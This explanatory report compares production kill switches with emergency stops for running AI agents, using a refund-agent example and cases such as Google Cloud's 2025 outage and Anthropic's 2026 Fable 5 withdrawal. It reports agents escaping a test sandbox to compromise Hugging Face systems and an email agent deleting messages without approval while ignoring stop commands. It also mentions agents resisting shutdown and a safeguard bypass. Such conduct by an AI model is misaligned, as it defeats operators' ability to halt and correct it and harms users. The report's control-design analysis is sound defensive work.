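# Production kill switches for deployed components and emergency stops for running AI agents

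## Stopping a component and stopping a job

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and carrying it out through other software. Organisations that run agents can halt them with two different controls. A production kill switch takes part of a live system out of service so that it accepts no new requests, but work already under way continues. An emergency stop ends or freezes work that agents have already begun, but the system can still accept new requests. Vendors, journalists and legislators use the phrase "kill switch" for either control.

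Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either pays the refund or escalates the case to a member of staff. One morning the shop releases a faulty version of the agent that approves refunds it should escalate. By the time someone notices, 40 cases are in progress and 200 are waiting, and the manager on duty says "stop it".

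That order could mean "start no more work on this release". The 200 waiting cases would then go to an older version of the agent or to staff, but the 40 cases in progress would finish under the faulty release. The order could also mean "end those 40 cases now". That would stop the faulty approvals in progress, but the next case would start on the same faulty release unless somebody had also withdrawn it.

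In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts two events from the summer of 2026 that illustrate the difference between stopping a component and stopping a job. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages up to 1 July. This was a stop applied to a component. In July, agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Withdrawing a product from customers would not have stopped these agents, because they were already running in a test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but it could act only on its own systems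 because the agents were running on someone else's.

### What the shop runs

Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to test systems. A deployed component is a versioned part of production that serves requests: a model, an agent release, a feature, or a connector that links an agent to another program. In the shop, the faulty release is one deployed component. The connector to the payment provider is another, and the shop could switch it off separately.

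An agent job is one run of the agent on one task, such as handling the broken kettle. Each job has its own state (the record of what it has done so far) and may have started sub-agents to handle parts of the task. Many jobs can run on one release at the same time. In this example, a job stays on the release it started with, even after the shop has moved newer jobs to another release.

A job affects the world through tool calls, which are requests from the agent to other programs, for instance to fetch an order, issue a refund or send an email. Some calls only read information and do no harm if repeated by mistake, but a call that issues a refund moves money. Most calls include a credential, which is a digital key or token that shows the sender has permission. If the payment provider stops accepting the credential, the job can keep running but can't pay anyone.

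Cases that the shop has accepted but not yet begun wait in a queue. A scheduler takes them off the queue and starts a job for each. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the systems that configure, start and stop the systems that do the work. The control plane also includes the settings service, where the shop stores its kill-switch flag, an on-off value that determines whether new jobs may use the release.

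TechTarget, a technology publisher, advises companies to keep an agent's kill switch in a separate control plane, outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot override or disable it. It also claims that any agent that can ignore a stop command will do so, but gives no evidence for this. The advice holds up without that claim, because the control that halts a faulty program should not depend on the program itself.

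The example rests on a few assumptions:

- 40 jobs are running, and each makes 3 tool calls a minute, or 120 calls a minute between them.
- 200 jobs are waiting in the queue.
- The software reads the kill-switch flag only when a job starts.

If a job reads the kill switch's flag only when it starts, switching the flag at 10:01 has no effect on a job that began at 10:00. Another company might build its agent to read the flag before every tool call, in which case the switch would also affect running jobs. Whether a kill switch affects work in progress therefore depends on its implementation, which can't be inferred from its name.

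### One name for two controls

The term "kill switch" is in wide use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Halting a request or a session stops running work. Halting a whole agent might also keep new work from starting, but a buyer would have to ask whether it does.

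TechTarget uses "kill switch" even more broadly. Its list includes a manual button on a dashboard, a "hard stop" that cuts network connections and terminates the agent's running environment, a quarantine that suspends one problematic session, and circuit breakers that trip automatically when, for example, spending passes a limit. In one of its examples, an agent issues refunds outside the refund policy, and TechTarget suggests that the kill switch might disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and force current sessions to halt.

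Disabling an agent keeps new cases away from it, but stopping the cases in progress is a separate operation that requires forcing current sessions to halt. Revoking tool access helps keep those sessions stopped. A team that built and tested only the disabling could see new requests turned away and wrongly believe that it had a working kill switch in TechTarget's full sense.

Lawmakers have adopted the same vocabulary. Perez cites a bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU AI Act's requirement for a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that this language makes stopping sound like a matter of installing the right device, when much of the difficulty lies in deciding who may use it and on what evidence.

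In this report, a *production kill switch* is a control that takes a deployed component out of service without a new software release, so the component can stay off while developers write, check and ship a corrected version. An *emergency stop* is a control that ends or freezes running agent jobs and prevents them from taking further actions. If the shop kills a job but one of its sub-agents keeps issuing refunds, the shop has not stopped the job.

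### The older distinction in machinery

Machine builders have long worked with a similar pair of controls. Their main electrical standard is IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The sixth edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), has separate clauses for emergency stop devices and emergency switching off devices. The IEC amended this edition in 2021, and the amendment was added to the European version in April 2025, according to the Estonian printing, EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025).

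An emergency stop deals with dangerous movement, whereas emergency switching off deals with electricity. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress. Electropedia's *emergency switching-off* (2022), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines the term as opening a switch to remove electric power from an installation and so avert or relieve a hazardous situation.

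If a worker's sleeve is caught in a pair of rollers, the rollers have to stop, but if a worker is touching a live conductor, the power has to be cut off because stopping the rollers can leave the conductor live. BSI's *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), the British printing of the standard, therefore recommends emergency switching off where only distance or an obstacle keeps people away from live parts, or where electricity could cause other harm.

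Even here, the names are confusing. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says people often confuse the two circuits. Eaton, another manufacturer, notes that the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive uses the term "emergency stop" throughout but never "emergency switching off".

The standard also sorts stops by what happens to the power to the actuators, the parts that make a machine move, such as motors or hydraulic cylinders. SFS's *Sähkötekninen sanasto* (2023), a Finnish vocabulary of machine safety, reproduces the IEC's definitions. An uncontrolled stop removes electrical power from the actuators to stop the machine, while a controlled stop keeps them powered as the machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* sets out the three categories based on this distinction. The table adds an example of each and the nearest counterpart for a refund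 job. The counterparts are an interpretation, since IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and has no rules for agent jobs.

| Stop category | Power to the actuators | Example | Nearest counterpart for a refund job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once (uncontrolled stop) | A fan loses power and its blades coast to rest | The shop kills the job's process in the middle of a step |
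| 1 | Stays on until the machine is at rest, then goes off | A lathe brakes its spindle to a standstill, then the motor loses power | The job completes its current call and saves its state, then the shop ends the process and cancels the credentials |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | A robot arm halts and holds a part in the air | The job freezes, with its state and credentials intact |

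An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. *Stop and emergency stop function*, guidance from the drive maker Kollmorgen, adds that a category 0 stop must take priority. Emergency switching off always produces a category 0 stop because it cuts the power supply. As an exception for emergency stops, BSI's text allows the machine to stay powered at standstill where removing power would create a new risk, provided that something monitors the standstill and removes the power if it fails.

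The same choice arises for the refund agent. Killing a job outright may leave a refund paid but missing from the shop's accounts, while letting the job finish its current call keeps the accounts in order but may let one more wrong refund through. ISO requires the stop to end the hazard in an appropriate manner without creating additional ones, which does not generally favor killing the job outright.

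Several of ISO's other rules apply to software almost unchanged. The emergency stop must always be available and override every other function. Its design must let a person decide to press the button without first working out what will happen next. Once used, the stop stays in force until a person resets it, and until then no start command may take effect on the stopped operations. Resetting must not start the machine; in BSI's text it only permits a restart. Schedulers often treat a job that ended early as a failure and retry it. If the shop stops 40 jobs and its scheduler restarts them a minute later, before anyone has reset the stop, that breaks the rule about start commands.

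BSI's text also says that a radio-controlled machine must stop automatically when the radio link has been down for a set time, and must not restart just because the link returns. Similarly, TechTarget recommends that an agent enter a locked or limited mode if the control plane loses its network connection.

ISO also requires that an emergency stop add to other protection and never replace it. In the shop, that other protection would be a cap on the size of refund the agent can pay without involving staff.

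### Where the analogy fails

A production kill switch prevents new jobs from starting but does not stop jobs already running, so it differs from emergency switching off, which cuts a machine's power supply. A motor stops when its supply is cut because it needs power at every moment, whereas a refund job needs its flag only at the start and keeps running if the flag is switched off later. Removing something a running job continuously depends on, such as its credentials or the computer it runs on, is closer to emergency switching off.

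The larger difference is where the effects take place. ISO uses the term "span of control" for the predetermined section of machinery that a particular emergency stop device governs. On a factory floor that section has edges, and an operator can usually see that everything inside them has stopped. The refund job acts by sending messages to other companies' computers. If the payment provider accepts a refund instruction and the shop kills the job one second later, the provider may still pay the customer that evening. Such a refund is an in-flight action, one already sent to another system that may take effect even though the sender has stopped. Switching off every computer in the shop would not stop it, though the provider might be able to cancel it. Otherwise the shop is left with compensation, a further action that cancels the effect of a completed one. Here that could mean reversing the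 refund, and the customer may well object.

Perez classifies stops by this kind of difference, from escalators to AI agents. An escalator's hazard is visible, and anyone nearby may press the button. A process plant has to shut down in sequence, and a stop on a railway affects a network. With AI agents, Perez argues, many actors share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may get around attempts to halt it. Axios similarly writes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

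Much of that discussion concerns agents that resist being stopped. The refund agent doesn't resist, but the shop still has a problem because ordinary messages keep taking effect after their sender is gone. The shop should therefore measure stop latency, the time from the order to stop until the last effect that the stop was supposed to prevent. For refunds, this requires the payment provider's records, because a dashboard only shows when the 40 processes ended.

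## How a production kill switch works

Taking a release out of service involves several programs, and each can add a delay. Suppose the shop's faulty refund agent is version 8 and the previous one is version 7. On the manager's order, an operator opens the settings service and changes the flag for version 8 from on to off. The settings service saves the new value in a database called the flag store. Nothing has changed for customers yet, because the programs that handle cases run on other computers.

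Each of those computers, or servers, keeps a local copy of the flag. Checking the flag store for every case would slow the work, and a failure of the store would hold up every case. A server can refresh its copy by polling, which means checking the store for changes at a fixed interval, or it can hold a connection open so that the store sends each change as it happens. A change sent this way usually arrives within a few seconds. If the shop's servers poll every 30 seconds, a server may keep using the old value for up to 30 seconds after the operator's click.

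During those seconds, the settings page already shows version 8 as off. To check whether the switch has worked, an operator needs to see how many servers have picked up the new value or, better, how many cases are still starting on version 8.

The check is a few lines of ordinary code:

```
function is_on(version):
    flag = local_copy[version]
    if flag is missing or flag is over 5 minutes old:
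        return default[version]
    return flag.value

when a case leaves the queue:
    if is_on("version 8"):
        start a job on version 8
    else:
        send the case to the fallback
```

The scheduler runs this code, so the language model plays no part in the decision. The fallback is what customers get while the component is off. The line about a missing or old flag handles the case where a server has lost its connection to the flag store.

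### Where the software reads the flag

The effect of the same check depends on where developers put it. Suppose each refund case takes ten minutes, the shop always runs 40 at a time, and the 40 now running are spread evenly between just started and nearly done. At 3 tool calls a minute, each case takes 30 calls, and the running cases have an average of 15 calls left.

If the shop reads the flag at admission, when it accepts a case into the queue, cases that arrive after the operator switches version 8 off go to the fallback. The 200 cases already in the queue have passed the check, so they still start on version 8, one after another, over the next 50 minutes. The last one finishes an hour after the switch-off.

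The pseudocode reads the flag later, when a case leaves the queue, so all 200 waiting cases go to the fallback and only the 40 running jobs continue on version 8. The last of those jobs finishes after ten minutes.

The shop could also check the flag before every tool call. Each running job makes a call about every 20 seconds, so all 40 would reach the check and stop within about 20 seconds.

| Where the software reads the flag | The 200 waiting cases | The 40 running jobs | Tool calls still to come from version 8 |
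|---|---|---|---|
| At admission | Run on version 8 | Finish on version 8 | About 6,600 over an hour |
| When a case leaves the queue | Go to the fallback | Finish on version 8 | About 600 over ten minutes |
| Before every tool call | Go to the fallback | Halt at their next call | None |

The counts in the table start once every server has the new value. With 30-second polling, the 40 jobs could make up to 60 more calls before that point, whichever design the shop uses. Most calls only look something up. If each case ends in at most one refund, the shop could issue up to 240 wrong refunds with the admission check and up to 40 with the check at the queue.

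Checking the switch before every call can interrupt a job halfway, perhaps between paying a customer and recording the payment. The check also cannot recall a refund that is already being processed. When the check refuses a call, the agent needs a clear answer. If the refusal looks like an ordinary technical error, the agent may retry or try to help the customer another way, such as by issuing store credit. The software around the agent should therefore end the job itself and pass the case to staff with a list of what the agent has already done.

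Developers can easily leave a gap in checks of this kind. Claude Marketplaces' newsletter issue *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (June 2026) lists a fix to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Companies can set central policies on which outside tool servers Claude Code may use, but it had failed to enforce them when a server reconnected. It presumably did enforce them on the first connection, so an administrator who tested only that would have thought the control worked.

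### Draining, cutting off and falling back

Letting the 40 jobs finish while refusing new ones is called draining. It is the normal way to retire a server or a release, and it causes little delay for an ordinary web page because each request takes a fraction of a second. An agent job can take minutes or hours, so operators usually set a deadline after which the system stops any jobs still running.

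Draining suits a version that is slow or expensive but gives correct answers. Version 8 approves refunds it should escalate, so each job left to finish may make another wrong payment. The shop would want to stop those jobs midway, but it can't do that with a flag that the software reads only at the queue.

While version 8 is off, something else has to handle the waiting cases. Version 7 could take them at once if it is still installed and can read any records that version 8 has written in a new format. A fixed rule might approve refunds below £20 and escalate the rest. Staff are the most careful fallback but also the slowest. Three people who each handle ten cases an hour would need nearly seven hours for 200 cases, not counting new arrivals. If nobody has planned for that load, the shop may be under pressure to switch version 8 back on before finding the fault.

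An error message can also be the right fallback. It at least shows the customer that nothing has happened yet, which is better than an automatic reply promising a refund that nobody is processing.

### Other ways to take a component out

Feature flags work inside the shop's own code, so developers have to write the check before the emergency. Other methods work from outside.

Traffic rerouting changes where new requests go. A gateway in front of the shop's servers could send refund cases to a group of servers running version 7, without any change to version 8. Jobs already on the version 8 servers stay there. Companies often reroute traffic between regions, which helps if a data centre loses power but not if the fault is in software that every region runs.

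A rollback replaces the new version with the earlier one. It doesn't need a flag, and it removes everything that came with version 8, including any unrelated repairs. It also depends on the earlier version still working. If version 8 changed the format of the order database, version 7 may fail on its first case. Rolling back by restarting the servers kills running jobs, while replacing the servers one at a time lets those jobs finish.

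Disabling one tool is narrower. The shop could switch off the connector to the payment provider, and version 8 could still look up orders and write to customers but couldn't pay anyone. Every payment call goes through the connector, so it is a natural place for a check that also affects running jobs. Some products now offer finer control. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), administrators of its Enterprise plans have been able to choose since May 2026 which connectors each group of staff may use, and which tools on each connector. In July, Anthropic added tools that let its Claude models send email and edit files in Microsoft 365, and an administrator has to enable them separately from the older tools for reading and searching.

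Withdrawing a model has the widest reach, since many agents and products may use the same model. It also affects jobs already running, because an agent calls its model at every step to choose the next action. If the provider refuses the next call, the agent can't choose what to do next. The job's process may still be running, though, and its credentials still work.

| Method | Scope | Speed | Fallback | What it leaves running |
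|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | One release or feature, for everyone or for a chosen group | Seconds to a minute | Whatever the code does when the flag is off | Jobs that have passed their last check |
| Traffic rerouting | New requests to one group of servers | Seconds to minutes | Another region or release | Jobs on the old servers |
| Rollback | A whole release, including its good changes | Minutes, or longer if the old version is no longer installed | The earlier version | Jobs on the new release, unless the rollback restarts their servers |
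| Disabling one tool | One connector, or one action on it | Seconds, if the connector checks each call | The agent works without the tool, or staff do that step | The job and its other tools |
| Withdrawing a model | Every agent and product that uses the model | Seconds to hours | Another model, or an error | The job's process, its credentials and any calls it has already sent |

The speeds are rough estimates for a team that has already prepared the method. They exclude the time it takes to notice the fault and agree on what to do.

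### When a server can't reach the flag store

A server that loses contact with the flag store still needs a flag value, and developers should decide in advance which value it will use. Continuing with the last known value is reasonable for a few minutes. After that, the value may be out of date, and the server may keep running a component that someone has already turned off in the store.

Engineers call a component that stays on without instructions "fail-open" and one that shuts off "fail-closed". The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. If the refund agent shuts off needlessly, customers wait for a member of staff. If it stays on when it should be off, the shop pays out money it may not recover. Fail-closed is the better default here, and TechTarget likewise advises that an agent should lock or limit itself when it loses the control plane. A feature that suggests kettles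 could reasonably fail open, since a few more bad suggestions would do little harm.

A newly started server has no last known value, so if it can't read the flag, it uses its built-in default. Suppose an operator switches version 8 off, the flag store then fails, and a server restarts. If the default is "on", that server will run version 8 again despite the operator's order. The built-in default for a risky component should therefore be "off", and a server should start work only after it has read the flag.

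The switch must also work when the component it disables is broken, but it may not if the two share parts. If the shop's operators reach the settings page through the same gateway that version 8 has flooded with requests, the page may not load. If the flag check is in the middle of the refund code, and that code crashes on its first line, the server never reaches the check. It is safer to give operators a separate route, with its own login and network path, and to check the flag before any of the component's code runs.

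Even a well-separated kill switch changes how a live system behaves, and that change can expose another fault, as it did in Cloudflare's December 2025 outage.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google had a kill switch ready when many of its cloud services failed in June 2025, but the outage still lasted for hours. The failure was in Service Control, the system that checks whether a customer's request is within its quota and allowed by policy. According to Google's incident report, which the company Ventrata reposted on its status page, Service Control runs separately in each region, but quota policies apply worldwide, so Google copies them to every region almost instantly.

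On 29 May, Google added a new quota check and released it region by region, the usual way to catch a fault before it spreads. But the new code would run only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did, so the release reached every region without the code ever running. The code had no feature flag and did not handle missing data. As a precaution, Google had included what it called a "red button" to turn off this one check.

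Two weeks later, at about 10:45am Pacific time on 12 June, such a policy arrived with blank fields. According to Google's report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) in *14th June 2025*, the policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the incident within two minutes, and within ten they had found the cause and were preparing the red button, according to BTW Media's timeline. Cyber Security News reports that they had deployed it within 40 minutes and that most regions recovered within two hours. A notice that Google published before its full report gave the incident's length as three hours, from 10:49am to 1:49pm, according to the summary in thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025). Some products had problems for up to an hour after that, and a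 few took even longer to recover.

So about 30 of the 40 minutes came after the engineers knew what was wrong, because they still had to put the existing button into effect across a worldwide system. At the refund agent's rate of 120 tool calls a minute, a 30-minute delay would allow 3,600 calls.

Recovery came later in us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, because the many copies of Service Control restarted at nearly the same time when the red button took effect there, and all requested data from the region's database. Cyber Security News describes this as a "herd effect" that overwhelmed the database. Service Control did not properly use randomised exponential backoff, the usual remedy, in which each program waits a random time before trying again, and waits longer after each failure, so that the requests spread out.

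If the shop repairs version 8 and releases all the waiting cases at once, it could overload the order database and the payment provider. Starting ten cases, checking the results and then starting more would take longer but be much safer.

A feature flag would probably have kept the damage smaller, because Google could have turned the new check on in one region and seen the crash there. The red button could help only after the crash had happened everywhere. The two controls may look alike in the code, since each is a value that turns a check on or off, but a new feature behind a flag is off until somebody turns it on in stages, while a feature with a red button is on everywhere from the start.

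An operator wants "off" to reach every server within seconds, but a bad entry can spread just as fast. One bad entry in Google's policy data stopped every region this way. A flag store can reduce this danger by sending "off" everywhere at once and "on" to one region at a time. It should also reject blank or malformed values before sending them anywhere.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

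A year later, Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US government order, not a software failure. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

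Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew the models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A switch can only separate users by information available to the system when a request arrives. Anthropic could distinguish between models, so its other models stayed available. It could also distinguish between customer organisations, and did so two weeks later.

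#### How long the switch took

Public records show how the withdrawal spread that evening. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 12:50am on 13 June, according to IsDown's copy, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). That was 8:50pm Eastern on 12 June if IsDown records times in UTC, as seems likely. At 9:01pm, Willison (2026) noted in *13th June 2026* that he could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat and coding products.

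He then ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. The request at 9:57pm got a normal reply. The one at 9:59pm got an error message that Fable 5 was not available, with a recommendation to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and more than an hour after the apparent time of the status notice. One account can't show when other customers lost access, but it does show that an announcement is poor evidence that a switch has taken effect.

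It is unclear how much of the delay was technical. The change from working to not working took at most about a minute on Willison's account, so the mechanism may have been quick, and most of the delay may have been spent reading the order and deciding how to comply. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. If that period started when the order arrived, Willison kept his access until about three hours past the deadline.

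Anthropic also had to cut off access for customers who used the models through other companies. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which the cloud provider AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Netlify, a web hosting company whose gateway passes requests on to AI models, reported on the morning of 13 June that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back. A developer following the incident could have taken "resolved" to mean that Fable 5 worked again.

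#### What happened to sessions in progress

Anthropic told developers that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error instead of being allowed to finish, and that new sessions would start on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian news site AM.ee. Requests that developers' own programs sent to Fable 5 would also fail.

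For an agent halfway through a task, this means the next request to the model fails. Any changes the agent has already made remain, so a coding agent might have changed only six of ten planned files. Anthropic's two statements on the episode do not include the number of sessions that ended this way or describe the state of the work they left behind.

Some agents may also have kept running on another model. A week earlier, Claude News' *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) had described a setting that lets Claude Code users list up to three fallback models, which the program tries in order when the main one is overloaded or unavailable. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents had a similar feature, and Claude Marketplaces lists "model not found", the type of error Willison received, among the errors that trigger it. An agent with such a fallback could lose access to Fable 5 in the middle of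 a task and continue on Opus 4.8 with the same credentials and instructions.

Withdrawing a model reliably stops that model from being used, but whether the job also stops depends on a setting that the agent's developer chose. If another model takes over, that is good for a company that wants its work to continue. It would be bad for the refund shop if the fault lay in version 8's instructions, because the new model would follow the same faulty instructions.

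Fallback settings can also bypass an administrator's restrictions. Claude Marketplaces reports a new option in Claude Code that also applies a company's list of permitted models to the default model and prevents individual users from widening the list. Without this option, an administrator could remove a model from the list while the default setting still pointed to it.

The fallback also has to remain available. Anthropic had long planned to retire two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, at 9am Pacific time on 15 June. After that, requests to them would return errors and would not be automatically redirected to another model. A team that had replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4 on the Friday evening would have lost Opus 4 on the Monday morning.

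#### How access came back

Restoring access took much longer than withdrawing it. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored their access. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July, Fable 5 became available worldwide in Anthropic's own products, with access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. A wider group of Mythos 5 partners still had to wait for talks with the government.

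The interruption lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than before. Because this fallback applies to single requests, Anthropic can keep the model in service while withholding one use of it.

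Programs have to recognise this kind of fallback. Claude Marketplaces notes that a blocked request returns the success code, with a separate field marking it as a refusal. A program that checks only for errors would treat the refusal as a finished answer. In the shop, an agent that made this mistake could close a case without deciding it.

Anthropic also limited subscribers' use of Fable 5. Until 7 July, several plans let users spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they needed usage credits. On 17 July, users lost access again because an error in such a rule meant the system wrongly required credits to select the model, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026). Anthropic announced a repair 16 minutes after its first notice and closed the incident after 1 hour and 11 minutes. Some users had to restart their applications to get the model back, because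 an open program may keep using the old setting until it reads the new one.

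## How an emergency stop for a running agent works

Switching off version 8 sends the shop's 200 waiting cases to the fallback, but an operator has to stop the 40 running jobs separately. The operator can apply that stop to the agent itself, the program that runs it, the computer it runs on, its credentials or the connections through which it acts. A stop applied further from the agent depends less on the agent's cooperation, but gives it less chance to leave its work in order.

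### Asking the agent to stop

An operator can send the agent a message telling it to stop. The message is added to the text that the model reads before it chooses its next action. Models often comply and can then report what they have done so far. But the model may not receive the message until a long step has finished, and may then misread it or give more weight to earlier instructions.

Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described a failure of this kind on X in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before doing anything, but it started deleting emails anyway. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the process.

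Yue thought the size of her inbox caused the problem. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one its conversation grew so long that the software replaced the older parts with a summary, which left out the instruction to wait. That could explain why the deletions began, but not why her later messages didn't stop the agent, since those were recent. Perhaps the agent did not read new messages until it had finished a batch of work. Her posts are the main evidence, and they aren't enough to determine why the messages failed.

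A better design has the chat software check for a stop command before passing any text to the model. The software sends the command to the program that runs the agent, so the model has no part in carrying it out.

### Cancelling the job

The model only chooses actions, and an ordinary program carries them out. That program can also check for a cancellation:

```
while the job is unfinished:
    if someone has cancelled the job: save state and exit
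    action = ask the model for the next action
    if someone has cancelled the job: save state and exit
    result = carry out the action
```

The loop needs the second check because a model can take several seconds to answer, and a stop order may arrive in that time. Neither check can run while the program is waiting for a tool to finish. To stop the tool as well, the program has to send it a separate request.

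#### Cancelling a tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) gives the July 2026 revision's rules for cancelling a request. If the tool is on the web, the agent's program closes the connection where it expects the answer, and the tool's server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. If the tool runs on the same computer, the program sends a cancellation notice with the request's ID.

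The server should then stop working on the request and send no answer. It may ignore the notice if it has already finished or has no way to cancel that request. If an answer arrives anyway, the agent's program should ignore it.

These rules work well for a web search, but they can leave a refund unrecorded. If the payment provider pays a customer just before the cancellation arrives, the server may send no confirmation, or the shop's program may discard it, so the payment never appears in the shop's accounts. After an emergency stop, the shop has to ask the provider about every payment request it cancelled.

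The tool's own code must also handle cancellation. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, part of the documentation for its Ruby developer toolkit, explains that the toolkit does not forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check regularly for a cancellation signal and exit by itself. The documentation also describes a case in which the calling program gets a "cancelled" error while the server runs the request to completion.

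Cancellation works differently for longer operations that use *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol. The extension lets a server answer a request with a task ID and do the work in the background. To stop that work, the agent's program sends a cancel request with the ID. The server must acknowledge the request, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may even end as "completed".

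The extension allows a program to delete its record of a task as soon as it requests cancellation. In an emergency, the shop should keep the record and continue checking until the task reaches a final state. It can't get a list of tasks from the server, because the July 2026 revision removed the request that provided one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the standard. If the shop loses a task's ID, it can no longer cancel the task through MCP.

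#### Cancelling another agent's work

An agent can also delegate work to an agent at another company. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for this, had its first stable release in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the calling agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. It sees only a task ID and a status, such as "working" or "completed".

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a request to cancel a task. The other agent's server will try to cancel it but may not succeed, since the task may have already finished or reached a stage where the server doesn't support cancellation.

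*Cancel Agent Task*, from the agent-building toolkit Agno, warns that a reply of "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel but does not prove that an active worker has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for Google's version of the request, tells developers to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. However, the caller would also stop receiving updates if the agent lost its connection and continued to work.

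By default, the call that delegates a task does not return until the task ends or needs input, according to Ghumare. A program that waits for the call to return may not know the task's ID while the task is running, and it cannot cancel the task without that ID. Developers can ask for an immediate reply instead, and they should do so for any task that might need an emergency stop.

#### Cancelling or terminating a workflow

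Some companies run long agent jobs in a workflow engine, which records each step so that a job can resume after a crash. Temporal, a widely used engine, lets operators either cancel or terminate a workflow. Cancelling sends a request to the workflow's code, which can clean up before it exits, but can also take a long time to act on the request or ignore it. Terminating closes the workflow immediately, before its code can respond.

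Termination doesn't necessarily end a step that is already running on another computer, even though it seems like the safer choice in an emergency. In Temporal, a long step receives notice that its workflow was cancelled or terminated only when it next reports its progress. If the developers didn't program it to report progress, it runs to the end.

### Ending the process

An operator can end the agent's process from outside, as Yue did. This works even if the agent's program is stuck in a loop or never checks for cancellation. It also destroys any unsaved data in the process's memory.

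Companies often run their agents on Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and replaces programs across a group of servers. When an operator deletes a running program, Kubernetes signals it to finish, waits for a grace period of 30 seconds by default, and then kills it. A well-written agent uses this time to save its state, but a badly written one ignores the signal and keeps making calls, so the 40 refund jobs could make up to 60 more calls before Kubernetes killed them.

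Operators can shorten the grace period or force an immediate deletion. In a forced deletion, Kubernetes removes the program from its records without waiting for confirmation that it has stopped. If the server has lost contact with the rest of the system, the agent may keep running there even though the operator's screen no longer lists it.

Ending the process also closes its connections. Under MCP's rules for web tools, servers must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, although they may be unable to act on it. Background tasks with their own IDs and tasks delegated to other companies' agents keep running, so someone has to cancel them separately.

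### Revoking the agent's credentials

Revoking the agent's payment credential works even if nobody has found the process. The hard part is getting the payment provider to reject the credential promptly.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, uses the term "kill switch" for a procedure with three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

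Suppose each refund job gets its own one-hour token when it starts. A job lasts ten minutes, so all 40 running jobs could finish with their existing tokens, but new jobs would have no token and could not start work. In the shop, Okta's three steps would have much the same effect as a production kill switch, even though they act on the agent's identity. To stop the running jobs, the administrator must revoke their tokens.

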